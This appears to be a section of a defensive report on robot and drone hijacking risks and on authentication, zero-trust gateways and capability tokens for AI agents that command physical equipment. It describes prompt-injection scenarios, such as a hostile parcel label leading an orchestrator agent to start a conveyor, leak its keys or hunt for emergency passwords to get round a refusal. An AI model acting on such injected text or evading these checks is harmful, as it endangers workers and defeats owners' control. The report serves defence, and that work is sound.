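| Step | Evidence by December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw can expose many robots | Romo and Shark vacuums, within reach of a single credential | Evidence |
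| AI helps people find or use such flaws | Claude Code in the Romo case; models moved a robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory | Evidence, from few cases |
| Hijacked robots can seriously injure people | Full control of walking robots in tests; staged attacks | Partly forecast |
| An adversary directs many kinds of robot together | None in these cases | Forecast |
| Authorities cannot regain control in time | DJI cut off access within days; SharkNinja took months | Forecast |

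The first step is much stronger than it was when RAND published the paper. But the robots that could be controlled remotely were vacuums, which can spy on a family or frighten a pet but could do little damage to a port. In 2024, hackers used Ecovacs vacuums to chase pets and shout racist abuse, according to The Verge. The more dangerous machines in these cases mostly had flaws that could be exploited only from nearby, and the largest demonstrated spread was from one robot to another. A catastrophe would require a product as strong as the walking robots that could be controlled remotely as widely as the vacuums.

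RAND also warns that robots could be one software update away from becoming hostile. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives this some support. An outsider could alter Unitree's firmware updates and its robots would still accept them as genuine. The problem seemed to affect every model the company sold in February 2026. However, an attacker would still need a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, and nobody had publicly shown one.

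No AI agent in the cases above took over a drone or robot on its own initiative. People chose the targets, except for Azdoufal, who found thousands by accident. Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues came somewhat closer when they ran their own AI agent on a G1 humanoid. The agent went from gathering information to preparing an attack on the maker's cloud service, but the researchers had put it there for that purpose, and it did not take control of other robots.

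### The pyramid of safeguards

RAND arranges safeguards against this risk in a three-layer pyramid. The base is safe design, so that a robot moves safely around people and goes somewhere harmless when it fails. The middle layer is security against hardware tampering and hacking. The top layer is law and regulation, such as liability for makers, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities.

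The base has the most general appeal because it doesn't depend on identifying the attacker. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the sensors, strength and computing power that its job requires, and observe that a hacked vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The Romo case supports this advice even for a small machine. An intruder couldn't listen through the vacuum if it had no microphone, and Azdoufal himself wondered why it needed one. But a robot with fewer abilities is also less useful, and the attraction of a humanoid is that it can do many jobs.

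The cases most strongly support the middle layer. Login checks, ownership checks and input validation, all established techniques, would have prevented most of the faults described above. Some of RAND's more specific proposals need more care. One would allow software updates only while a robot is wired to an authorized charging station. That would make remote tampering harder, but a robot that accepts altered updates would also accept them through a cable, so it must also verify where an update came from. The restriction could also delay urgent repairs for robots that are away from a station.

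Another proposal would require robots to have receivers that respond to warning signals, and a mode in which a radio command shuts them down safely. This could stop a hijacked robot, but it would also create a new command path. On the Vision 60, where such a path has no login, an intruder could use the emergency stop as easily as the operator could. A drone that anyone can order to land is safer in some respects but easier to steal. The receiver would need the same authentication as every other command path.

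RAND's list also includes a ban on AGI in the software that controls mobile robots. The robots would instead use narrower AI for navigation and set tasks. Such a ban would not have covered VicOne's robot dog, which ran on a model trained for a few simple gestures and still misread a flyer. RAND concedes that makers might follow the wording of a ban but not its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many robots.

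In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission moved to keep Chinese humanoid robots off the American market, citing hijacking and tampered updates among its fears, according to Antipov (2026), in *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности*. Unitree's record gives those fears some basis. But SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics are American companies, and a rule based on where a robot was made would have left their customers just as exposed. Requiring every maker to check who may command each machine would cover all three companies.

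## Checking who sends a command: authentication and zero trust

A machine must identify a sender before it can check whether that sender may command it. Several of the controllers and robots described above never identified senders. Others checked once, when a phone paired with them or a program logged in, and then accepted every command that followed. Under zero trust, every request needs its own approval, and being on the right network is never enough to get it. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), by Rose, Borchert and colleagues, which NIST published as SP 800-207.

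### One start command under zero trust

In the NIST design, a decision component compares each request with the owner's rules, and an enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. This works only if there is no other way to reach the machine.

Suppose the warehouse's owner installs a gateway, a small computer between the network and the conveyor's PLC, as the enforcement point. The orchestrator tries to start the belt.

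1. The orchestrator connects to the gateway and proves its identity. Nothing has reached the PLC yet.
2. The gateway sends the decision component the sender's identity, the requested action and the name of the machine.
3. The decision component looks up the policy, which lets the orchestrator start and stop the belt but not change its speed.
4. It also checks the state of the orchestrator's computer, such as whether it has current updates and runs only approved software.
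5. If everything is in order, the gateway passes the start command to the PLC. Otherwise it blocks the command and records the attempt.
6. The PLC runs its own program, which still keeps the motor off if the safety guard is open.

The access rule A(s, a, o) used only the sender, the action and the object. The zero-trust rule has more inputs:

Z(s, a, o, d, c) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here d is the state of the sender's computer and c is the circumstances of the request, such as the time of day and the sender's recent requests.

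Rose and colleagues describe two ways to reach a decision. The owner can list conditions and allow a request only if it meets all of them. Alternatively, the decision component can give each input x a weight w and allow the request if the total reaches a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

A score allows for small irregularities, which suits an office where people travel and change laptops. It is less suitable for controlling a conveyor, because a strong login could make up for a computer that fails its software check.

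The NIST design grants access for one session at a time, and a session may contain many commands. If the orchestrator opens a session at eight and an intruder compromises its computer at ten, the gateway could still be accepting commands from that computer at noon. The owner can require a new access decision before every start, which adds a short delay. The delay is acceptable for a conveyor that starts a few dozen times a day, but not for a drone that needs steering corrections many times a second. The drone's owner would have to authorize a whole flight and rely on the drone's own limits during it.

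### How a program proves its identity

A program often proves its identity with a pair of mathematically linked keys. It signs data with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A certificate is a file in which a trusted issuer confirms that a public key belongs to a particular program or device.

When somebody visits a shopping site, normally only the site presents a certificate. In mutual authentication, both sides present one, and each signs fresh data to prove that it holds the matching private key. The gateway and the orchestrator can then verify each other's identity. If the orchestrator didn't check the gateway, an impostor gateway could collect its tokens or report that a moving belt had stopped.

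A thief can use a stolen key for as long as it stays valid, so shorter lifetimes are safer. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which NIST is considering for agents, gives cryptographic identities to running programs. In its best-known implementation, SPIRE, a helper on the same computer gets details from the operating system about the program requesting an identity, such as which account runs it. If the details match an entry that the owner registered, the helper supplies a certificate that expires after an hour by default, and renews it as needed. This removes the need to keep a permanent password in a settings file.

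An hour is long enough for an attack like the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's laboratory. The check also verifies only which program is running, not what it has read. After reading a hostile parcel label, the orchestrator is still the same program under the same account, so it will get its next certificate as usual.

Many systems authenticate a program and then give it a bearer token, which works for anyone who copies it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends proof of possession, which makes a copied token useless without a secret key.

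Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one version for the web. The client creates a pair of keys, and the server that issues the token puts a fingerprint of the public key in it. The client then sends a new signature with every request:

σ = Sign(sk; method, address, time, n, H(token))

The private key is sk, n is an identifier that the client never reuses, and H(token) is a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server verifies σ, checks that the public key matches the one named in the token, and rejects a proof that is too old or reuses an n. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce σ without sk.

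The signature covers the web address but not the body of the request. If the ground station has a separate address for each drone, a proof made for drone 2 won't work for drone 4. If the drone's number is in the body, DPoP doesn't protect it, and the system has to rely on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering in transit.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

An agent that can read its own key can also leak it. A prompt injection might get the agent to paste the key into a message, or the agent might write it to a log while trying to fix an error. Anything the agent reads, including the key, usually also goes to its model, which may run on another company's computers.

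The key is safer in a separate component that the agent cannot inspect, such as a program running under another account or a dedicated chip. The agent proposes a request, the component adds the proof and sends it, and the agent sees only the reply. SPIFFE usually gives the private key to the program being identified, but the owner can instead give it to a proxy, a program that handles the agent's connections. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a software company's submission to NIST, similarly recommends assigning identity and authentication factors to the agent's environment.

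If the signing component approves everything the agent proposes, it becomes a confused deputy, and the agent can misuse the key without ever seeing it. The component therefore needs its own narrow rules, such as signing only start and stop requests for the conveyor. Even a component that approves everything has advantages over giving the agent the key. An intruder can use the key only while controlling the agent, cannot take it to another computer, and loses access as soon as the owner turns the component off.

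### Secure protocols for controllers, drones and robots

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data and commands between industrial equipment from different makers. It can authenticate the software at each end with certificates and, separately, the person using that software. But it also permits anonymous users and connections without security, and default settings vary between products.

*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (Dahlmanns et al., 2020) reports an internet scan for systems that used the OPC UA standard. Of the systems the scan could reach, 92% had problematic security settings, including 24% with security functions disabled. Several hundred devices shared one certificate, so an intruder who extracted the key from one device could impersonate the others. The scan shows that buying equipment with a secure protocol is not enough, but its percentages don't apply to industry as a whole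 because it is six years old and covered only systems exposed to the internet.

CIP Security lets devices on EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in factories, authenticate each other with certificates or shared keys, and it can also encrypt their traffic. A later extension can authenticate users. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide from five US agencies, plants often disable such features to simplify integration or keep older equipment working.

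Many drones that run open-source flight software use a protocol called MAVLink. Version 2 can add a signature to each message:

g = the first 48 bits of SHA-256(k ‖ m ‖ ℓ ‖ t)

The sender computes a signature by joining a secret key k, the message m, a number ℓ for the radio link and a timestamp t end to end, then applying SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of k and rejects the message if the result differs or the timestamp is older than the last one. This prevents an intruder from altering commands or replaying old ones, though anyone in range can still read them. A single random guess at the signature has a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance of being correct, or about one in 281 trillion.

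Everyone who commands the drone uses the same key, k, so if the ground station and an engineer's handset both hold it, the drone can't reliably tell which of them signed a command. In the warehouse, the ground station would have to check that the inspection sub-agent is allowed to fly drone 2, because the drone would receive only a correctly signed command from the station. The owner should also use a different key for each drone, so that a key taken from one doesn't control all four.

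SROS 2 provides security tools for ROS 2, an open-source framework used to build many robots. A robot usually runs several programs that exchange messages, such as one that reads the camera and one that drives the wheels. SROS 2 can give these programs certificates and signed lists of the message channels each may use, so a compromised camera program could not send commands to the wheels. A permissive setting lets programs without certificates run unsecured. This is convenient during development but dangerous if a maker leaves the setting on.

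| Protocol | What it authenticates | On by default? | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC UA security | The software at each end; optionally the user | Varies by product | Wide support; many exposed systems had weak settings in 2020 |
| CIP Security | The device at each end; optionally the user | Usually needs to be set up | Often disabled; share of plants unclear |
| MAVLink 2 signing | Any sender that holds the shared key | No | Share of drones unclear |
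| SROS 2 | Programs within and between robots | No | Share of robots unclear |

None of these protocols can determine whether a person or an AI agent chose the command. If an agent uses an engineer's software and login, an OPC UA server will record the engineer as the sender.

### Gateways for machines that cannot check

Many old controllers cannot run authentication software, according to Capra and colleagues. When a controller cannot use a secure protocol, CISA and its partners recommend putting the old protocol inside a secure tunnel. A gateway in front of the controller authenticates the sender, decrypts the message and passes it on in the old format.

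A gateway that acts as a simple tunnel checks only who is connecting. Once the orchestrator has authenticated, the gateway would forward a new speed or a new controller program as well as a start command. To enforce the warehouse's policy, the gateway has to interpret the old protocol and check each command against a list. The guide describes separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. These would let the orchestrator change the start request but not the speed setting.

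The PLC behind the gateway still doesn't check who sends a command. Someone who plugs a laptop into the wrong socket or connects a modem for a contractor can bypass the gateway and command it. Removable drives are another way in. Capra and colleagues report that Booz Allen traced 60% of the incidents of unknown origin at one global manufacturer to USB devices that insiders had carried in. The company's other defences may have stopped more of the network attacks, so the figure is not typical of all incidents, but a gateway would not have blocked those drives. The owner therefore has to lock the cabinet, remove spare connections and check periodically for new ones.

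An intruder who takes over the gateway gains all its access to the controllers behind it, which was the danger with the gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory. Because remote-access systems and devices at the network's edge often serve as enforcement points, the agencies advise updating them more often than controllers.

A gateway can also simply break down. If it blocks everything when it fails, nobody can command the belt over the network until somebody repairs it. If it lets everything through, the belt stays available, but an attacker can remove the check by crashing the gateway. Engineers have reason to worry about the first outcome. Suppose the PLC is reachable 99.99% of the time and the gateway works 99.9% of the time, with independent failures. Commands can then get through

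0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.89%

of the time, so yearly downtime for remote commands rises from about 53 minutes to nearly 10 hours.

It is still better to block all commands to start the conveyor, because a delayed parcel is less serious than a belt that moves while a worker is clearing it. An emergency stop should be wired directly to the equipment, so that it works whatever happens to the gateway. Losing control of a cooling pump could be dangerous whether it is on or off, so its operators would need a local panel, and the controller would need a program that keeps the process safe without instructions from the network.

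### Why a plant cannot copy an office

The agencies published their guide on April 29, 2026. They want industrial sites to adopt zero trust, but call the blanket use of office-style measures "neither reasonable nor feasible". A mistaken refusal of access might keep a plant operator from controlling running equipment, whereas in an office it might just keep somebody from opening a document.

Many industrial processes also run continuously, which leaves little time for updates or tests. Even an ordinary network scan can knock an old device offline. These devices also keep few records, so a decision component has less evidence. Security staff may not understand the process, and the engineers who do may know little about zero trust, so the guide recommends that they plan changes together.

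The agencies advise against connecting the office's identity system directly to the plant's, because intruders who steal office passwords could then use them to reach the controllers. Remote workers should enter through a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only entrance. It can require a second form of proof even when the machines behind it cannot. The guide also recommends a second form of proof before anyone changes a controller's program, and notes that existing plants often use physical access for this purpose. That would be a strong defence against an AI agent, because a stolen password would not let it turn a key in a cabinet.

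The agencies call emergency access "non-negotiable". Operators may need special accounts that bypass the normal checks, and the guide suggests making these accounts short-lived and auditing them strictly. Such accounts are also attractive targets. If a password is stored in a shared file, an agent looking for a way around a refusal could find it.

The guide generally puts signing ahead of encryption. A forged command can do more harm than an overheard one, and encryption can delay messages that have to arrive on time. The agencies also argue that with signing alone, an expired certificate won't halt operations because the messages remain readable. This is true only if the controller keeps acting on messages it can no longer properly authenticate. Owners have to decide whether that is acceptable for each command. For example, the warehouse's belt could refuse a start command signed with an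 expired certificate but still accept a stop command.

The guide gives advice and leaves owners to adapt it. The US Department of War had already set out 105 zero-trust activities for its industrial systems in November 2025, 84 at its target level and 21 at a more advanced level. Capra and colleagues note that the department doesn't expect most systems to carry out all 105.

### NIST's project on agent identity

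In February 2026, NIST proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) that would build example systems from commercial products and publish a guide to them. In the proposal, NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how owners should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries.

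The February paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a session on what NIST had learned from them. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the paper used "AI".

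*Back to the Future* draws on these comments and criticizes five common practices:

- People give agents their own logins.
- Agents carry keys and tokens that stay valid for a long time.
- Agents get broader access than they need.
- Agents run under a user's local account.
- Owners rely too much on asking a person to approve each step.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. In the warehouse, the gateway's log could then show that the orchestrator started the belt on the shift manager's behalf. NIST acknowledges that this is mostly established advice, but developers in a hurry are ignoring it. NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

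A separate NIST request about the security of AI agents drew similar answers. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security practices remain relevant but need adapting. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that wanted verifiable credentials for agents, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity products and would benefit from such requirements, but the cases of shared and stolen credentials described earlier also support the advice.

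The NCCoE proposal's example uses are office work, security analysis and software development, none of which involves an agent that commands physical equipment. The proposal also excludes, for now, outside agents from untrusted sources. If a delivery company's agent asks the warehouse to move a parcel, the project will not initially address how the warehouse should identify that agent.

The standards are also unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring problem at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. She asks what such identities might reveal about the people the agents work for. A log that links every agent to a person makes accidents easier to investigate, but it also records what that person asked for and when.

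### Which takeovers authentication stops

Authentication works best against senders with no valid credential. Stronger passwords would have blocked many of the scripts aimed at Siemens controllers, and a required login would keep strangers from steering the Vision 60 robot through its open interface. In the warehouse, a gateway that authenticates senders and applies the owner's policy would stop the inspection sub-agent from starting the belt directly. Proof of possession would also stop the sub-agent from using a token it found in the orchestrator's log.

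A software flaw can let an intruder bypass authentication. The WAGO controller that Forescout tested had a service that let outsiders run code without logging in, so a stronger password would not have helped. A gateway without a similar flaw could have kept outsiders from reaching that service. Authentication without authorization, which checks who a user is but not what that user may do, can also leave a whole fleet open to misuse, as it did with the DJI vacuums.

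Authentication cannot stop an agent that misuses its own valid identity. If the orchestrator signs a command a with its private key sk, then anyone with the public key pk will find that

Verify(pk, a, Sign(sk, a)) = true

for every a. The result is the same whether the command came from the shift manager's request, from text on a parcel label or from the model's own idea of how to finish sooner. If the label leads the orchestrator to start the belt, the gateway will find a valid certificate, a healthy computer and a permitted action.

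People who work on zero trust have recognized this limit for years. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might induce a software agent to perform a task that the attacker had no permission to perform. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same distinction about the identity systems now being developed for agents on the web, which can establish who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

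Zero trust can catch some misuse by checking the circumstances of a command. A start command at three in the morning, or twenty in a minute, would look suspicious even with a valid signature. But a single improper start command during working hours would look normal. The owner could set a stricter rule, though each false alarm would stop parcels and give staff a reason to turn the rule off.

A separate identity for each agent still makes misuse easier to deal with afterwards. The owner can tell which agent sent the command and revoke its credentials without disconnecting the others. Revocation takes effect quickly only if the gateway checks for it before each command or the credentials expire soon after they are issued. It only prevents further commands, so somebody still has to stop a belt that is already moving.

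## Capability tokens: permissions that can only be narrowed

After a gateway identifies a sender, it must decide what that sender may do, usually by checking a list of permissions. A capability token makes the list unnecessary. It is an unforgeable credential that specifies which actions are permitted on which objects, and the sender presents it with the command. The holder can derive a narrower token for another agent, which is called attenuation, but cannot derive a broader one.

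### Permission lists and capability tokens

With a permission list, the gateway applies the access rule A(s, a, o) to the sender s, the action a and the object o. For a capability token t, write C(t) for the set of action and object pairs that t permits. The gateway allows a request if

t is genuine and (a, o) ∈ C(t)

The sender's name no longer affects the answer, although the gateway may still record it.

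This matters when one program acts for another. Hardy's compiler could not have overwritten the billing records if it had used a capability from the customer to write the debugging output, because the customer had no capability for the billing file. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) argue in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* that ruling out confused deputies requires combining designation, which identifies the object, with authorization.

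Suppose the warehouse's inspection sub-agent reads a hostile parcel label and asks the orchestrator to start the conveyor. If the orchestrator uses only the token that came with the request, the conveyor doesn't start, because the sub-agent has no token for it. But the orchestrator also holds a conveyor token for the shift manager's tasks, and the gateway would accept that one. Capability tokens therefore prevent this confused-deputy problem only if the orchestrator uses the token that came with the request. It would be unwise to leave that choice to a language model that has just read the label, but the software around the model can make it by giving each task access only to the tokens that came with that task.

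### From protected memory to macaroons

In 1966, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities for computers that run several programs at once. Each program has a list of capabilities, and each capability points to an object, such as a section of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The operating system keeps the list where the program cannot alter it.

That protection ends when a capability leaves the computer, because the recipient can edit its bytes. In 2014 Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, which use cryptography to prevent such edits. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and some data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key or work out the key from the fingerprint.

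The server that issues the macaroon has a secret key K. It gives the macaroon an identifier, id, and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each restriction rᵢ then goes into a new fingerprint, with the previous fingerprint as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

The holder of a macaroon with n restrictions gets the identifier, the restrictions and only the last fingerprint, sₙ. To add a restriction, the holder computes sₙ₊₁ and leaves sₙ out of the copy it passes on. The recipient can't remove the new restriction, because that would require sₙ, which nobody can compute from sₙ₊₁. Altering an earlier restriction would change every fingerprint after it. The server, which knows K, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the fingerprint it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

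A machine needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also make new ones. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that this makes every verifier a potential forger. The risk may be acceptable for a few well-protected servers in one company. But if all four warehouse drones held the same K, someone who extracted it from one drone could issue permissions for the other three.

### Checking a chain with public keys

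Biscuit and UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) are newer token formats that replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. The details differ, but a typical chain works as follows. The issuer has a private key sk₀ and gives the matching public key pk₀ to every machine that will check tokens. It signs the orchestrator's grant g₁ together with the orchestrator's public key:

σ₁ = Sign(sk₀; g₁, pk₁)

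The orchestrator writes a narrower grant g₂ for the sub-agent and signs it with its own private key. It includes the sub-agent's public key and a fingerprint of the first token, t₁:

σ₂ = Sign(sk₁; g₂, pk₂, H(t₁))

The ground station uses pk₀ to check σ₁. A valid σ₁ establishes that pk₁ belongs to the holder of g₁, so the station can use pk₁ to check σ₂. The station never needs sk₀, and an intruder who copies all its verification keys can't forge a grant. In systems that require proof of possession, the sub-agent also signs its command with sk₂.

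A chain like this can cross company boundaries. The warehouse could give a delivery company's agent a token that lets it request only the release of that company's parcels. The agent could pass a narrower token to one of its sub-agents. The warehouse's gateway could check the whole chain with the warehouse's public key, so nobody at the delivery company would need a warehouse account.

Biscuit expresses restrictions in a version of Datalog, a logic language for rules and queries. This allows detailed conditions, but the machine that checks the token must run a logic engine, and a hostile token could contain rules designed to overload that machine's processor. UCAN arranges commands in a hierarchy, so permission for a general command includes the more specific commands under it.

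Prakash criticizes UCAN because its nested tokens grow quadratically with the length of the chain and its identifiers involve blockchains. Zagidulin and Caballero describe a newer design in which tokens can refer to earlier ones by fingerprint and an identifier can simply be a public key. Neither criticism applies to a system that does both.

### Intersections and expiry

Let C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ be the sets of commands permitted by the grants in a chain, and let e₁, e₂, …, eₙ be their expiry times. The last holder has the authority

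C = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

until

e = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A system can enforce this in two ways. Macaroons let a holder add any restriction, and the server requires a request to satisfy all of them. If a holder adds "up to 100 metres" to a macaroon that says "up to 60 metres", the limit is still 60. A system can instead reject any chain in which a later grant is broader than the one before it. In a chain that passes, the intersection of the grants is the last grant.

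Suppose the issuer gives the orchestrator a token at 9:00. It permits flights by drones 1 to 4, up to 60 metres from the ground station, for 60 minutes. At 9:15 the orchestrator grants the inspection sub-agent drone 3, up to 20 metres, for 10 minutes. The sub-agent's authority is

- drones: {1, 2, 3, 4} ∩ {3} = {3}
- distance: min(60, 20) = 20 metres
- expiry: min(10:00, 9:25) = 9:25

| Time | Sub-agent's request | Orchestrator's grant | Sub-agent's grant | Result |
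|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:18 | Fly drone 3 to 15 metres | Covers it | Covers it | Permitted |
| 9:19 | Fly drone 4 to 15 metres | Covers it | Wrong drone | Refused |
| 9:20 | Fly drone 3 to 35 metres | Covers it | Too far | Refused |
| 9:30 | Fly drone 3 to 15 metres | Covers it | Expired | Refused |

The orchestrator could have ordered all three refused flights itself, so only the narrower grant caused the refusals. The sub-agent can't get around them by signing itself a new token for drone 4, because the ground station would detect that the new grant was broader than the old one.

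Expiry needs care with machines that move. If drone 3 is still in the air at 9:25, the station will refuse the sub-agent's next command, even if that command is to land. Either the drone therefore needs its own program for returning safely, or the owner has to accept landing commands after a token expires.

### The 2026 draft on Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a capability token for AI agents that builds on OAuth, the web standard for access tokens. An Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT) lists the tools an agent may call and limits the arguments it may supply. The orchestrator's token could permit calls to a "fly" tool for drones 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a distance of at most 60. The sub-agent's token would narrow this to drone 3 and a distance of at most 20.

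The ground station would verify each signature and compare each token with its parent. It would reject a chain if a token adds a tool, loosens a limit on an argument, expires later than its parent or exceeds the permitted number of delegations. It would also reject a chain containing a type of limit it doesn't recognize, because ignoring the limit would remove a restriction that somebody meant to enforce.

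If a token limits any of a tool's arguments, a command to that tool must include every argument the token names and no others. Later tokens must keep the same list of arguments. This prevents an agent from adding an argument nobody considered, but it requires the owner to plan ahead. If the first token limits the drone and the distance but omits speed, the orchestrator can't add a speed limit for the sub-agent. The owner would have to name speed in the first token, even if any value was acceptable there, and every command would have to state a speed.

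Each token contains a fingerprint of its parent, which ties it to one task. The orchestrator might have separate tokens for a shelf inspection and a stocktake, both covering drone 3. Without the fingerprint, the sub-agent could attach its inspection token to the stocktake chain, and the log would record the flight under the wrong task.

The sub-agent must also sign every command. Unlike a DPoP signature, this one covers the name of the tool and all the arguments, so nobody can change the drone's number in transit. The signature is valid only within about 30 seconds of its timestamp. That still leaves time to replay a command, so the draft requires enforcement points to store the identifiers of earlier commands whenever repetition could cause harm, as it could at a ground station for drones.

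The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Niyikiza posted the first version on March 16, 2026, and the current version, the second, on June 15. The current version expires on December 17, 2026. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF says to cite drafts only as work in progress. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which supplies the reference implementation.

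Niyikiza describes the rule for comparing a token with its parent as new, and its formal verification is unfinished. An automated search found no counterexample with up to 8 limits and 8 values. That is encouraging for a warehouse with four drones, but it doesn't prove the rule works for larger tokens.

*Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, enforces narrowing, expiry and a maximum chain length without contacting the issuer. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a verifiable record of delegations to ordinary OAuth tokens. Because these proposals compete, an owner who adopts one of the formats now may have to replace it later.

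### OAuth token exchange

OAuth already has a published standard, called token exchange, for obtaining a narrower token. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and requests one with less authority for the sub-agent. The server applies its own policy and issues the new token.

| | OAuth token exchange | AATs |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the narrower token | The authorization server | The agent that holds the broader token |
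| When an agent must contact the server | At every delegation | Only for the first token |
| What enforces the narrowing | The server's policy | Every enforcement point that checks the chain |
| Record of the chain | The token can name earlier agents; the server can log each exchange | The signed tokens themselves |
| Limits on arguments | Possible with an extension | Built in |
| Status | Published standard | Individual draft |

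The token exchange standard lets a token name the agents that acted earlier, so Prakash's claim that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authorization is too strong. But the ground station can't use those names to verify that each grant was narrower than the last, and has to trust the server instead.

That trust has some advantages. A server can refuse a grant for reasons that aren't recorded in any token, such as a worker having entered aisle 3 after the orchestrator received its permission. The owner can also see every delegation in one place, whereas with AATs the orchestrator can create tokens that the server has no record of.

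AATs are more useful when the server is unreachable or the agents belong to different companies. Speed is a weaker reason to use them. In Prakash's two-agent test, described below, the language models took about 2.7 seconds, so even a server that took a tenth of a second to reply would add less than 4% to that time.

In February 2026 a contributor to the OAuth mailing list reported a possible weakness in token exchange: a compromised intermediary might be able to submit two tokens that did not belong together. Ayesha asked in reply whether the server needed to check both the permitted agent and the intended recipient, or only one of them. The report remains unconfirmed.

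### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) also lets agents narrow tokens themselves. It is designed for agents that call tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication.

AIP uses a short token for a single grant and a Biscuit chain for longer delegations. The first block in a chain sets the permitted tools, the spending limit, the expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each further block narrows the permissions and must state the purpose of the delegation. The agent that does the work can add a final block reporting the result and the cost. The block's signature proves who made the report, but the report may still be false.

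Prakash measured two implementations, written in the programming languages Rust and Python, on an Apple laptop with an M3 Max processor.

| Measurement | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check a single-grant token | 0.049 ms | 0.189 ms |
| Time to check a chain with five delegations | 0.745 ms | 0.447 ms |
| Size of that chain | 2,448 bytes | 2,196 bytes |

The protocol added about 0.2 milliseconds to each tool call over an HTTP connection within the same computer. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it accounted for an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. A laptop can therefore check a chain quickly compared with the time a language model takes, but these tests didn't measure how long the check would take on a drone's much slower processor.

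Prakash also tested six kinds of attack, such as using a tool outside the grant or presenting an expired token, with 100 attempts of each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. A system using ordinary signed tokens rejected four of the six kinds, and one without authentication rejected none.

The 600 attempts are weaker evidence than they seem, because repeating the same rule violation 100 times adds little. The two kinds of violation that only AIP caught were exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the purpose blank. Ordinary tokens have no rules about either, so they could hardly have caught them. An agent can also easily get around the purpose rule by writing "shelf inspection" on any delegation, whatever its real purpose. A comparison with a working OAuth server would be more informative, and Prakash lists one as a next step.

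A token with a 50-cent limit does not keep a running total, so it does not cap everything its holder spends. If the orchestrator has a 50-cent limit and gives ten sub-agents the same limit each, they could spend $5 between them, so some other component has to add up the spending.

### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's evaluation

Zagidulin and Caballero edited an evaluation of competing specifications for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The foundation's working group agreed on the text on November 17, 2026, but the steering committee has not yet approved it. The evaluation scores each specification against seven requirements and treats proof of possession as desirable but not required.

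It mainly compares OAuth with three systems based on capability tokens: UCAN, zCaps and KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System). In the zCaps format, the web address of a resource can define the limits. KYA-OS adds records of who is responsible for an agent.

| Requirement | OAuth | UCAN and zCaps | KYA-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower grants | Through the server only | Yes | Yes |
| Distinguishes an agent from the party responsible for it | Yes, but weaker with shared secrets | Partial | Yes |
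| Resists confused deputies | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Expresses detailed policies | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Delegation through several agents | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Checks across organizations | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| A party in the chain can revoke a grant | Partial | Yes | Partial |

Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that capability systems are the only viable basis for delegating authority, but that none is complete. UCAN and zCaps allow extra conditions but have no shared vocabulary for them. For a token to mean "only while nobody is in the aisle", the warehouse's owner and the drone's maker would first have to agree on how to express that condition and how the drone would check it. Zagidulin and Caballero suggest combining capability tokens with a separate policy language.

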